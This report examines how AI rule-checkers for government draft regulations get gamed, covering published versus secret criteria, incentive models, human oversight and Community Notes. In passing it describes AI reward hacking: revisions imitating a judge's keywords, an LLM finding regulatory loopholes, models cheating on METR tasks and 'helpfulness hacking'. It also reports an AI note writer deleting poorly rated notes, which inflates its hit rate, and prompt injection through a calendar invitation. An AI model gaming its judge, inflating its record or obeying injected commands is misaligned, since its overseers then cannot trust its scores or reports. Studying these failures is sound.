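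Writing can come to exploit a judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program repeatedly revised an AI system to raise its score from an LLM judge. The judge was sensitive to certain keywords, and the revisions gradually began to imitate them because that was an easier way to raise the score than being more precise. The same study describes six attempts to make another judge agree with experts about the quality of 54 software projects. The judge matched the expert label exactly for 25 projects at the first attempt and 28 at the sixth. The only attempt that exceeded the earlier ceiling kept the criteria unchanged and made the judge write its reasons before its score.

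These AI systems learn from thousands of scores, whereas a human drafter might see a few dozen. The gap closes if the drafter searches with software, as in the lobbying system Schneier and Sanders imagined.

AI systems can also find gaps in rules on their own. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, leaving out later amendments that had closed loopholes. They trained an LLM to propose strategies that would do well under each regulation, without asking it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61% of the loopholes the amendments had closed. Without this training, the LLM matched 54% when it generated the same number of strategies in one go.

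Each time the model found a loophole, the researchers added a clause to close it. The model then found subtler ones, and the cycle didn't settle, just as repeatedly retraining a checker may never settle. There are two reasons for caution. The model's original training data may have included some of these loopholes, since they came from public sources. And another LLM simulated what each strategy would achieve, so the model could have been exploiting the simulator instead of the rule. Liu and colleagues tested the second possibility and found that the trained model couldn't reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would rate higher.

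Their model looked for ways around rules and didn't draft any. But an AI checker's instructions are also a short set of rules, with stated criteria that only partly express their purpose, so I expect a similar search would work on them.

AI systems' shortcuts can also make their abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half of the software tasks that take a person 11.3 hours, counting attempts to cheat as failures. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to over 270 hours. METR considers neither figure robust.

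### When a judge's validation lapses

Dietz argues that an AI judge's ratings can stop matching those of human experts once the people being assessed build the same judge into their own process. This happens openly in search research, where one team uses an LLM to grade search engines and other teams put a similar LLM inside their engines because it improves the results. Dietz compares the outcome to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 that one search method returns, which would give that method a perfect score regardless of its quality.

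A passing verdict can become less reliable even as the drafts improve. Suppose a ministry tests a checker on 100 drafts, of which experts consider 60 good and 40 flawed. The checker passes 55 of the good drafts and 5 of the flawed ones, so its verdicts match the experts' 90% of the time. The ministry then gives every drafter a copy, and they all revise until their drafts pass. Of the 35 flawed drafts that the checker had rejected, they repair 15 and only reword the other 20. Now 75 of the 100 drafts are good, up from 60. But all 100 pass the official check, so the share of passing drafts that are good drops from 92% to 75%, and the ministry cannot tell from the verdicts which 25 are flawed.

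Some of the decline would happen even if nobody reworded anything to get past the checker. An LLM judge can distinguish texts only by qualities it can detect. Once most drafts have those qualities, the judge will give good and excellent drafts similar scores, even if experts could easily tell them apart.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that combining several AI judges or varying their instructions offers less protection than it appears to. Developers can add anything an evaluator adds to its judge to their own systems and train against it, but they can't do the same with a fresh human judgement.

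Dietz's position paper draws on other people's experiments and doesn't estimate how quickly a judge's validation lapses. For a rule-checker, the speed would depend on how many drafters can run the tool, or one like it, before they submit. Where an agency uses the same tool to draft and to check, as the US Treasury may, every drafter can run it from the first day.

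## Should the checker's criteria be public?

An agency could hide its checker and the criteria to stop drafters from tailoring proposals to them. But honest drafters would then have nothing to learn from, and an applicant whose proposal failed would struggle to show that the checker was wrong.

Publishing the criteria causes problems too. U.S. News, which ranks American law schools, published the weight it gave each measure. According to *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018), some schools then cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test score, and created make-work jobs for their graduates to raise their employment figures. In 2010 U.S. News signalled that it would become less open about its method.

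The idea of keeping people guessing goes back to at least 1830, when the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood recommended more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals for the same reason.

### Rewarding one of two tasks at random

Ederer and colleagues worked out when this kind of uncertainty helps. They start from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which people neglect whatever isn't scored, and add the assumption that people know better than their employer which tasks they find easy.

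Suppose a ministry wants drafts with both good definitions and good cost estimates. Anna needs one hour to earn a point for definitions and an hour and a half to earn one for cost estimates. For Ben, the times are reversed. Each works 30 hours, and the ministry doesn't know who is better at what.

1. The ministry announces a bonus of $100 for every point. Anna can earn 30 points for definitions and nothing for costs, which pays $3,000, or 12 points for each, which pays $2,400. She works only on definitions, and Ben works only on costs.
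2. If the ministry knew Anna's strengths, it could pay her $150 for each point on costs. The balanced draft would then earn her $3,000 as well, so she would have no reason to neglect costs. Ben would need the opposite scheme. But if the ministry lets them choose, Anna will take Ben's scheme, which pays $150 a point for definitions, and earn $4,500 without estimating any costs.
3. The ministry announces instead that it will toss a coin once the drafts are in. The winning task will pay $200 a point and the other nothing.

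The table shows Anna's options under the coin toss.

| Hours on definitions | Hours on costs | Bonus if definitions count | Bonus if costs count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | $6,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| 21 | 9 | $4,200 | $1,200 | $2,700 |
| 12 | 18 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |

If Anna and Ben both strongly dislike risk, each will choose something close to the last row, with the tasks reversed for Ben. The ministry then gets balanced drafts from both without knowing which task each is better at. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published schemes with a fixed rate per point can get both kinds of people to work on both tasks.

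The result holds only if people dislike risk enough to give up some of their average bonus to avoid it, and the ministry may have to pay them more to accept the gamble. The ministry must also need both tasks done together and not know which one each person finds easier. Otherwise, a published scheme would do better. Randomness is most likely to do better when people only slightly prefer one task, or when they are very averse to risk and the scores measure their work accurately.

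The condition about risk is a problem for rule-checkers. A trade association that submits a hundred proposals a year can expect its good and bad luck to even out, so it can behave like someone in the first row, but a small town with one proposal can't. Random scoring would therefore change the behaviour of the most practised proposers the least.

The comparison also covers only simple published schemes. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate published scheme could match the random one's incentives at lower cost, but they think such schemes would be hard to describe and understand. In the example, though, a fairly simple one works. If the ministry pays $200 for each point of the *lower* score, Anna earns nothing by writing only definitions and $2,400 by balancing her work, with no coin toss. Software can run every test on every draft, so an agency could easily publish a rule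 like this. Random choice is more useful for expensive tests, such as phoning factories to check a cost estimate.

In this model, "gaming" means putting too much effort into the easier task, and Anna's points represent real work. If an LLM can write filler that scores well on both tasks, a drafter who doesn't know which task will count can ask it for filler for both.

### When a secret pass mark backfires

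Anna knows both possible formulas and the odds. If an agency hides the whole formula, drafters have to estimate it, and their mistakes can hurt the agency as well as themselves. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as

error when people respond to their estimate of the rule − error when they respond to the rule itself

A positive price means that the agency would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

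If the pass mark is secret, a small error in guessing it can cause many good drafts to fail. Take 100 drafts with honest scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, where those above 60 are good. As in the earlier example of padding, drafters can add just under 20 points, so the agency sets the pass mark at 80. If it publishes the mark, all the good drafts pass and no others do. Now suppose it keeps the mark secret and drafters believe it is 78. Those with honest scores between 60 and 78 pad their drafts to 78 and fail. Those between 78 and 80 think they are safe, add nothing and fail too. The agency rejects 20 good drafts because the drafters' estimate was two points too low.

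Secrecy can also help. If the agency had made no allowance for padding and published a pass mark of 60, 20 flawed drafts would have passed by padding. If it had kept that mark secret and drafters had believed it was 58, they would have stopped at 58 and failed. Ghalme and colleagues also find that secrecy can reduce errors, although their results mostly favour publication when an agency has already designed its rule to withstand gaming.

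The damage can add up when an agency keeps changing a secret checker. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In some cases, the number of wrong decisions grows by a factor of roughly

1/(1 − γ)

where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people give more weight to old versions. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 10. These are worst-case results, so an ordinary agency might lose much less. They also count only wrong verdicts, and don't measure whether people's work gets better or worse.

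Even when a decision-maker chooses its rule at random, it may do better to tell people which rule was picked before they respond. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) explains that hiding the pick reduces the decision-maker's control over how people behave. This is compatible with the case of Anna and Ben because the goals differ. The ministry wanted people to hedge by doing both tasks, while the decision-maker here only wants to classify people correctly, which is easier when it can predict what they will do.

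### What people are owed

There is a moral case for publishing the criteria, as well as one based on accuracy. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller drew eight principles from the mistakes of King Rex, a fictional ruler who tries to make good law and keeps failing. Two of them apply directly to checkers. Rulers must publish their laws, and officials must apply the laws as written. *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) recounts Fuller's view that judging people by unpublished laws showed "indifference" to their ability to govern their own conduct.

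H. L. A. Hart replied that Fuller's principles were only rules of efficiency, since rules for poisoning people could satisfy them too. But the practical argument may be enough to justify publishing a checker's criteria, since people can't deliberately follow a standard they don't know.

How much it matters to publish the criteria depends on who is writing and what effect the verdict has. A family applying for a funeral grant has a strong claim to know the test a binding checker applies. A ministry that receives optional advice on a bill has a weaker claim, though citizens may still want to know why the wording changed. If a draft can't proceed unless it passes, the checker's criteria work like a law about how to write laws, and Fuller's argument applies more strongly.

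His principle that laws should be applied as written also means that publishing a general standard may not be enough. Suppose an agency says it wants "clear" rules, but its software mainly counts definitions. A drafter who writes a clear rule with few definitions could do what the agency asked and still fail the check.

If the software is secret, citizens may never discover that its rules differ from the official ones. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Citron describes how programmers can change rules when they translate them into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, asked people seeking food stamps whether they were beggars. It also applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Hearings offer limited protection because hearing officers tend to assume computers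 are right. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) adds that people found automated decisions hard to challenge when systems kept no record of how they reached them.

Citron wants vendors of such systems to release their source code to the public. That would be less useful for an LLM checker than for Colorado's software, where a reader could find an unlawful income limit in the code, because an LLM's code doesn't contain a readable rule for each verdict. The closest equivalent is to publish the instructions given to the model and let people test it.

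### Who learns a secret

Even when the criteria are secret, some proposers usually learn more about them than others. A proposer can find a hidden pass mark by repeatedly submitting drafts that score halfway between the highest known failure and the lowest known pass. On a scale from 0 to 100, seven attempts narrow the mark to within one point, if the proposer can control the draft's score that precisely. A large company may be able to make seven attempts in a few months. It can also hire the official who wrote the checker's instructions, which a small town probably can't afford.

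In an experiment on loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections, who had fewer other people's results to learn from. Outsiders sometimes organise to work out the criteria together, as in Germany, where a public project collected people's data to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. But if an agency relies on drafters to do this with its checker, it loses much of the protection of secrecy while keeping the disadvantages.

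LLMs may reduce the insiders' advantage, since anyone can ask one what a checker is likely to reward. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, this advice worked about as well as knowing the rule. That helps newcomers and gives agencies less reason to keep criteria secret.

People who lack good information about the criteria act on guesses. In the experiments on AI assessment, people presented themselves as more analytical because they assumed AI valued this. The researchers also worked with a start-up whose hiring software didn't use AI, yet applicants who thought an AI was assessing them still reported changing their behaviour (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). A drafter could similarly remove every "reasonable" from a bill in the mistaken belief that the checker flags the word.

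*How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse, 2025) recommends "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates. The paper's experiments support this indirectly, because the change in candidates' behaviour disappeared when people questioned their own assumptions. But publishing the criteria would correct only mistaken guesses. If a checker really does penalise the word "reasonable", publishing that rule will give drafters a better reason to delete the word.

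### What an agency can disclose

"Transparency" covers several kinds of disclosure, and an agency can choose some without the others.

| What the agency discloses | Use to an honest drafter | Use to someone gaming the checker |
|---|---|---|
| The standard, in ordinary language | Shows what to aim for and gives grounds for an appeal | Little, unless the standard itself is a poor proxy |
| The model and its prompt | Lets the drafter check that the instructions match the standard | Makes it possible to build a private copy |
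| The weight given to each criterion | Shows which faults matter most | Shows which work to neglect and where filler pays best |
| Past verdicts, with reasons | Provides worked examples and precedents | Provides passing texts to imitate |
| Unlimited trial runs | Catches mistakes before submission | Allows a search through many wordings |

The standard is the easiest part to justify publishing. If a drafter can meet it only by writing a better rule, knowing it gives very little help to someone trying to game the checker. An agency that worries about revealing its standard has probably chosen a bad one, such as a minimum number of definitions.

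Publishing past verdicts is also valuable, especially when the agency includes failures and explains them. Newcomers can then learn what insiders already know. Someone trying to game the checker can copy phrases from successful drafts, but the explanations also help critics notice when similar drafts get different results.

Whether to allow trial runs is harder to decide, because they greatly help both honest drafters and people gaming the checker. An agency could limit each draft to three runs. In the earlier example of repeated paraphrasing, cutting the number of attempts from ten to three would lower the chance of changing the verdict from 58% to 23%. The agency could also return a list of faults without a score, so that drafters learn what to repair but can't easily see whether a cosmetic change gained two points.

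These limits don't work if the agency has published the prompt and uses a model that anyone can buy, because drafters can then run as many trials as they like themselves. The model and prompt are therefore better candidates for restricted access. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, argue that regulators should be able to test scoring systems and that individuals should have a real chance to challenge scores that harm them. An agency could give its prompt to a court, an ombudsman and independent researchers without posting it online. But everyone else would have to trust them to notice if the instructions depart from the published standard.

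*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a theoretical model of partial disclosure, in which a decision-maker releases enough information for qualified people to pass, but too little for unqualified people to game the criteria. A checker of draft rules might do this by asking for "evidence that affected businesses can comply". A drafter who has spoken to the businesses can supply the evidence in almost any form, while someone inventing it would benefit much more from knowing exactly what the checker looks for.

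### A public standard with unannounced tests

An agency can also publish everything it might test and hide only which tests it will run on a given draft. Citron wants source code to be public, but she is open to some secrecy in testing. She proposes that agencies test automated systems on hypothetical cases written by independent experts, and keep changing the cases. She also suggests they consider keeping the details confidential, so that vendors can't program their systems to give the right answers to those cases alone.

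Suppose an agency publishes ten requirements for draft rules but has time to check only three for each draft. If it announces which three, a drafter can ignore the other seven without being caught. If it picks three at random after submission, a drafter who neglects one requirement has a 30% chance of being caught. The chance rises to 53% for two neglected requirements and 92% for five.

Whether a 30% chance of getting caught is enough to deter someone from skipping a requirement depends on the consequences. If skipping it saves 20 hours and getting caught adds 80 hours of delay and rewriting, the expected loss is 24 hours, so it is better to do the work. If getting caught adds only 50 hours, the expected loss falls to 15 hours and skipping saves time on average.

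Evidence from hospitals and schools partly supports keeping tests hidden. Some English hospitals brought in extra staff when they knew that inspectors were measuring waiting times. Doing this would be harder if they didn't know the dates. But in Chicago, teachers cheated about as much in years with a new version of the test as in years with an old one. A teacher who changes answers after the exam doesn't need to know the questions beforehand. Hidden tests therefore seem better at preventing selective preparation than falsification.

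Chicago's 2002 retest is the closest of these cases to a surprise inspection. The classes of teachers who had probably cheated lost more than half their reading gain, which showed that a controlled second test can detect inflated scores. It did not show whether teachers would have cheated less if they had expected a retest, which is the most important question for an agency hoping to deter gaming.

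Random tests can also be unfair, because two drafts may have the same fault and only one fails, simply because the agency tested that one for it. The agency can reduce this unfairness by explaining the fault and letting the drafter correct it, though an easy correction weakens the deterrent. The agency also has to prove that it chose the tests at random. In the model by Ederer and colleagues, letting the employer choose the formula afterwards has much the same effect on effort as choosing it by coin toss. In government, that freedom would let an official give the hardest tests to proposals they dislike. Having an outside body draw the tests, and publishing the draw with the verdict, would make this harder.

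### What would settle the dispute

An agency with many similar drafts could run an experiment. It would use the same checker throughout and randomly assign drafting teams to four conditions: no information about the criteria, the standard with past verdicts, full disclosure with unlimited trial runs, or a published standard with a random choice of tests. Experts who didn't know the scores or the conditions would then rate the drafts.

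If the supporters of secrecy are right, full disclosure should raise scores more than it raises expert ratings. The ratings should rise too if the supporters of publicity are right, and teams new to the process should catch up with experienced ones. The experiment would need to last for several rounds, because secret criteria may work well at first and then leak. It would also need to keep teams from sharing what they know, which would be difficult within one ministry.

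The result could show how much accuracy an agency gains or loses by publishing each kind of information, but not whether Fuller is right that people are owed the rules by which others judge them. Even if a secret checker made slightly fewer mistakes, a family refused a grant could reasonably ask what standard they had failed to meet. Someone would have to decide how many extra mistakes are worth accepting to give them an answer.

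## Safeguards that limit the feedback, and their record

People who think the second-order risk is manageable accept most of the evidence of gaming, but they point out that gaming rarely made a measure worthless. In Chicago, randomly chosen classes kept most of their gains on the retest, and English hospital waits did get shorter. The worst failures happened where a lot depended on a score and nobody compared it with anything else until it was too late. Besides choosing what to publish, a ministry adopting a checker can limit how much depends on its score and compare the score with other evidence from the start.

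The weakness of this argument is that a safeguard can be formally in place but have no effect, as when a reviewer approves every draft. Each safeguard therefore needs its own evidence. Most of the existing evidence comes from courts, hiring, mobile phones and social media, so it applies only partly to draft rules.

### Giving the score less weight

Making the checker advisory is the simplest way to lower the stakes, but it helps less than one might hope. Danish ministries followed most of the advice they were free to ignore, and people still changed how they described themselves when they expected an AI to assess them before a person made the decision.

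A ministry can also give the score less weight than its accuracy seems to justify. Frankel and Kartik (2019) explain why this can lead to better decisions in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. As in the earlier pass-mark example, the ministry can't simply subtract the padding, because some proposers are better at padding than others.

In the model, the ministry sees a score

x = η + mβγ

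where η is the honest score, γ is the proposer's skill at gaming, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is the weight the ministry gives the score. A higher weight makes everyone pad more, and it also widens the gap between skilled and unskilled proposers. The table works through Frankel and Kartik's main example, in which honest scores and gaming skill vary equally and are unrelated. The error is 1 if the ministry ignores the score altogether.

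| Weight on the score | Error because padding blurs the scores | Error from misusing the scores the ministry sees | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right if nobody games) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (where retraining settles) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (the best weight) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As in the earlier retraining example, the best weight is lower than 0.68, where retraining settles. At 0.68, the ministry is making the best use of the scores it has, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. But it immediately reduces padding, which makes every score more informative. This benefit outweighs the harm until the weight reaches 0.59.

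Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts the error by only about 9%, and the lower weight may be hard to keep, because a new analysis of the data will then suggest 0.74. Frankel and Kartik expect competing institutions, such as colleges that use the same admissions test, to raise the weight. A ministry that is the only body approving a rule has more freedom to keep the weight low.

The advice also assumes that adaptation is pure gaming. If people raise their scores by writing better drafts, the ministry may want a higher weight to encourage them. It therefore makes sense to set a separate weight for each feature. Dead cross-references can keep their full weight, because the only way to improve that part of the score is to fix them. Polished explanatory notes should carry much less weight.

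*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports the best test of this idea, a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. The researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones, and paid them according to an algorithm's predictions. Some could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the algorithm predicted that they had a high income. The researchers also paid people to change particular habits, to find out how hard each was to fake. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls.

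The researchers then built a rule that took these differences into account. When participants learned how the rules worked, ordinary rules performed 23% worse on average, while the adjusted rule performed about 8% worse. A published score can therefore keep most of its value if its designers know what is easy to fake.

A ministry could run a small version of this by asking a few drafters to raise each part of the score as fast as they can without changing what the rule does, and recording how long they take. The results would soon be out of date, since a new LLM could cut two hours of padding to two minutes. Phone habits are much simpler than legal text, so the Kenyan figures are weak evidence of how well an adjusted rule-checker would resist gaming.

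### An audit of thirty drafts

The ministry needs an independent audit to find out whether proposers are gaming the checker anyway. In the earlier example of 100 drafts, 66% of the passing drafts were sound when proposers gamed the checker, and 95% were sound when they repaired their drafts. If experts read a random sample of 30 passing drafts, they would find about 20 sound ones after gaming and about 28 after repairs.

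These numbers will vary a little by chance. After gaming, the sample would usually contain between 16 and 24 sound drafts. After repairs, it would contain between 26 and 30, because only four flawed drafts passed in total. The two ranges don't overlap, so 30 drafts are enough to distinguish gaming from repairs.

The ministry should decide in advance which result would make it act. Before anyone adapted, a sample of 30 would have contained about 26 sound drafts. If the ministry investigates whenever experts find fewer than 24 sound drafts, it would miss the gaming in this example about 3% of the time. If nothing had changed, it would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time.

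Milder gaming is much harder to detect. If the share of sound drafts fell from 87% to 80%, the expected number in the sample would drop only from 26 to 24, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ministry would need more than 400 drafts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and few ministries write that many. The ministry could pool drafts from several years or with other ministries, but it would keep relying on the checker in the meantime.

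If two experts each spend four hours on every draft, an audit of 30 drafts takes 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's time. Using one reader would halve the time but make mistakes more likely. If the experts misjudge one draft in ten, they will report about 19 sound drafts after gaming and 26 after repairs, a smaller gap than they would report if they made no mistakes.

The experts shouldn't know the scores, and they should read some rejected drafts too, because a sample of drafts that passed won't include a good rule that the checker blocked. They also have to assess work that the checker doesn't measure, such as consulting the factories.

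An audit can expose inflated scores, as Chicago's retest did. But if drafters' careers came to depend on the audit, they would start writing for the experts, and the audit could lose its independence.

Some institutions therefore keep one measure that never affects rewards or penalties. OpenAI, for example, says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that during training it does not show automated graders a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before answering. A ministry could similarly survey the officials who apply its rules and never use their answers to judge individual drafters.

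### Why human reviewers often fail

Most governments rely on an official who can overrule the software, which is quicker than an audit. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for this kind of oversight and concluded that the evidence doesn't support these policies.

Some policies ban decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can comply by having someone approve whatever the machine recommends. Other policies give officials real discretion, but officials often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrode tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, it was often to detain people the tools had recommended for release. A third group of policies calls for "meaningful"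 oversight, usually with explanations of how the tool works. In several experiments, explanations made people trust the tool more even when it was wrong.

Green's larger concern is that a human reviewer makes a bad tool look safe. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that if a score may only support decisions judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it. A ministry faces the same problem if it says its checker improves decisions but never influences them.

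Warning reviewers doesn't seem to be enough. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some got advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. Others got advice from one that used both, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The two groups were equally likely to follow the advice.

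In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to overrule the system. A government lawyer reviewing a bill the minister badly wants is in a similar position and may need more than the formal power to object.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Nine studies found this bias. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks like their normal work, while five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a stranger would commit another crime. An experienced lawyer reading a draft bill may be less prone to this bias than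 much of the research suggests.

Training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. But the cadets were about as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. It is hard to identify those judges before deciding whom to trust.

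### What lets a reviewer disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Similarly, a busy reviewer who can pass a draft with one click but has to write a three-page memo to stop it will usually pass it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should know they may overrule the system, that their training should include cases it got wrong, and that they need information about its confidence and limits when they make the decision. Under its conditions, overruling the system also shouldn't hurt their careers, as it would if managers counted only how many files they finished. A ministry could test whether the review is working by planting a few flawed drafts that the checker passes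 and counting how many the reviewers stop.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. In the 100-draft example, after gaming, 18 drafts fail and 82 pass, including 28 flawed ones. If the ministry sends only the 18 failures to a lawyer, the lawyer might rescue the six that are sound but would not see any of the 28 flawed drafts that passed. To catch those, the ministry also has to have reviewers check some of the drafts that passed.

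### Competing models and a human jury

A ministry could also use several checkers, because wording that fools one may not fool another. In September 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, warned against letting an AI decide which projects get funding. He was responding to an experiment suggesting that commands hidden in a calendar invitation could trick ChatGPT into revealing private data, according to The Daily Hodl (2025). Buterin expected applicants to put similar commands, along with "gimme all the money", in as many places as they could.

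He suggested an open market instead, where anyone could contribute or check a model and a human jury could evaluate it. ForkLog reports that he saw the variety of models and the built-in incentives for their makers as advantages. He was describing a design rather than the results of a trial.

Suppose a ministry uses three checkers, each of which passes 90% of sound drafts and 20% of flawed ones, and accepts a draft if at least two pass it. If the checkers make unrelated mistakes, the ministry will accept 97% of sound drafts and only 10% of flawed ones. If they all make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing. Real checkers would probably fall in between, since many LLMs seem to favor LLM-written prose. A determined proposer would also look for wording that gets past at least two of them.

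The jury may therefore matter more than the number of models. It could read a few drafts chosen at random, and the ministry could pay each model's owner according to how well the model had predicted the jury's verdicts. Owners wouldn't know which drafts the jury would read, so they would have a reason to make their models accurate on all of them. But the payments would reward predicting what jurors like, and a juror can mistake a persuasive draft for a good one.

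### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the closest working example of people judging AI proposals. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to write notes too, but human ratings still determine which notes the public sees. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had argued for this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*.

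Popularity alone doesn't get a note published. The scoring algorithm predicts each rating as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's own generosity, and i_n is the note's helpfulness score. The last term measures how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint. If only one political side likes a note, that term explains its good ratings and i_n stays low. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, which makes it harder for a group of allies to push it through.

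Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report the results so far in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Several of them run the system for X's owner, so this is a company's account of its own product. An AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes that count. A 10% hit rate allows 50 notes a day and a 20% rate allows 500. About a year after AI writers joined, the daily number of notes that people rated helpful had grown by 86%. In June 2026 the team's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings.

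That writer adapts its notes thoroughly to the people who judge them. For each post, it drafts up to three notes with each of two language models, and another model selects the best by predicting how people will respond. Other models then filter out notes that seem likely to fail. After submitting a note, the writer checks the first few ratings and deletes the note if they are poor.

Deletion saves volunteers' time, but it also protects the writer's record. Suppose 15 of a writer's 100 notes turn out helpful and five unhelpful, for a hit rate of 10%. If it deletes those five before they get their final status, the rate rises to 15%, even though it wrote the same notes. An agency that lets proposers withdraw drafts just before a bad verdict could end up with statistics inflated in the same way.

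This much adaptation may be what readers need, but the results can't establish that, because the team measured whether people found notes helpful, not whether the notes were accurate. Li and colleagues had warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which AI systems learn to write convincing but wrong notes, and also expected a drift towards a bland, inoffensive style. The team cites a study that found 97% of examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but that study came out in 2024, before AI systems could submit notes. Repeating it on AI notes would be a good independent audit.

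A separate field test had less impressive results. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of notes from the researchers' AI writer reached helpful status and 1% reached unhelpful status, compared with 18% and 4% of human notes. The AI may have written more cautiously, but it also submitted its notes later and collected fewer ratings, which makes either status harder to reach. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a later feature, from February 2026, in which X's model Grok revises its draft in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions.

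A ministry would find this system hard to copy in full. A volunteer can read a note in a minute, but an expert may need half a day for a draft rule, so a jury could judge only a sample. Requiring support from people who usually disagree also works better for some questions than others. Factory owners and unions might well agree on whether a definition covers the right equipment, but they may never agree on a safety rule that costs the owners money, even a good one.

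### Appeals, ownership and expiry dates

Appeals help an honest proposer whose draft fails by mistake, but they do little about gaming, because proposers don't appeal against passes they didn't deserve. Appeals also miss many ordinary mistakes. Green notes that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to use it. A ministry could also let outsiders challenge passes. A union, for instance, could point out that an impact statement never mentions its members.

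Whoever controls the checker can also change the results without editing a draft, as the World Bank's staff did when they altered countries' data. An office outside the ministry should therefore control the checker's instructions and keep a public log of when they change. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies the assessment of an AI system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action, and notes that one public body may both justify and scrutinise the assessment. But if the separate office depends on the ministry for money, it would have the same conflict of interest as a credit-rating agency.

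Green would also have agencies justify each tool in a written report before they use it. The report would explain why the tool suits the decision and provide evidence that human oversight of it works. The agency could use the tool only after the public had reviewed and approved the report. This could stop a bad tool early, but the approval would come before any proposer had adapted to the tool, so it addresses the first-order risk much better than the second-order risk.

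Permission to use the checker could expire after two years unless a new audit supports renewal. But the 2017 US tax cuts show that an expiry date has little effect if everyone expects an extension. Renewal will be almost automatic if the ministry has dismissed the lawyers who used to do the checking. The ministry should also test the checker again on recent drafts whenever the model or its instructions change, or when scores start to bunch just above the pass mark.

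Finally, the ministry can record each draft's score and the version of the checker that produced it, then track how the adopted rules work in practice. Lawsuits, early amendments and complaints from officials would be useful evidence, but only about the drafts that became rules. If low-scoring drafts never go ahead, the ministry can't learn whether they would have worked just as well. It could choose at random a few drafts that narrowly failed, have people review them carefully, and adopt those that seem sound. Comparing these with rules that narrowly passed would show whether the pass mark separates better rules from worse ones.

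### An order of adoption for a ministry

A ministry with about 100 drafts a year could introduce these safeguards in the following order. The evidence in the table comes from other settings, so applying it to draft rules takes some judgement.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Run the checker on last year's drafts and have experts read 30 that it passes, before drafters see the tool | Evidence: without an earlier measure, nobody could tell how much of the English hospitals' improvement was real |
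| 2. Publish the case for the checker and get approval from outside the ministry | Judgement: Green's proposal responds to well-documented failures, but is itself untested here |
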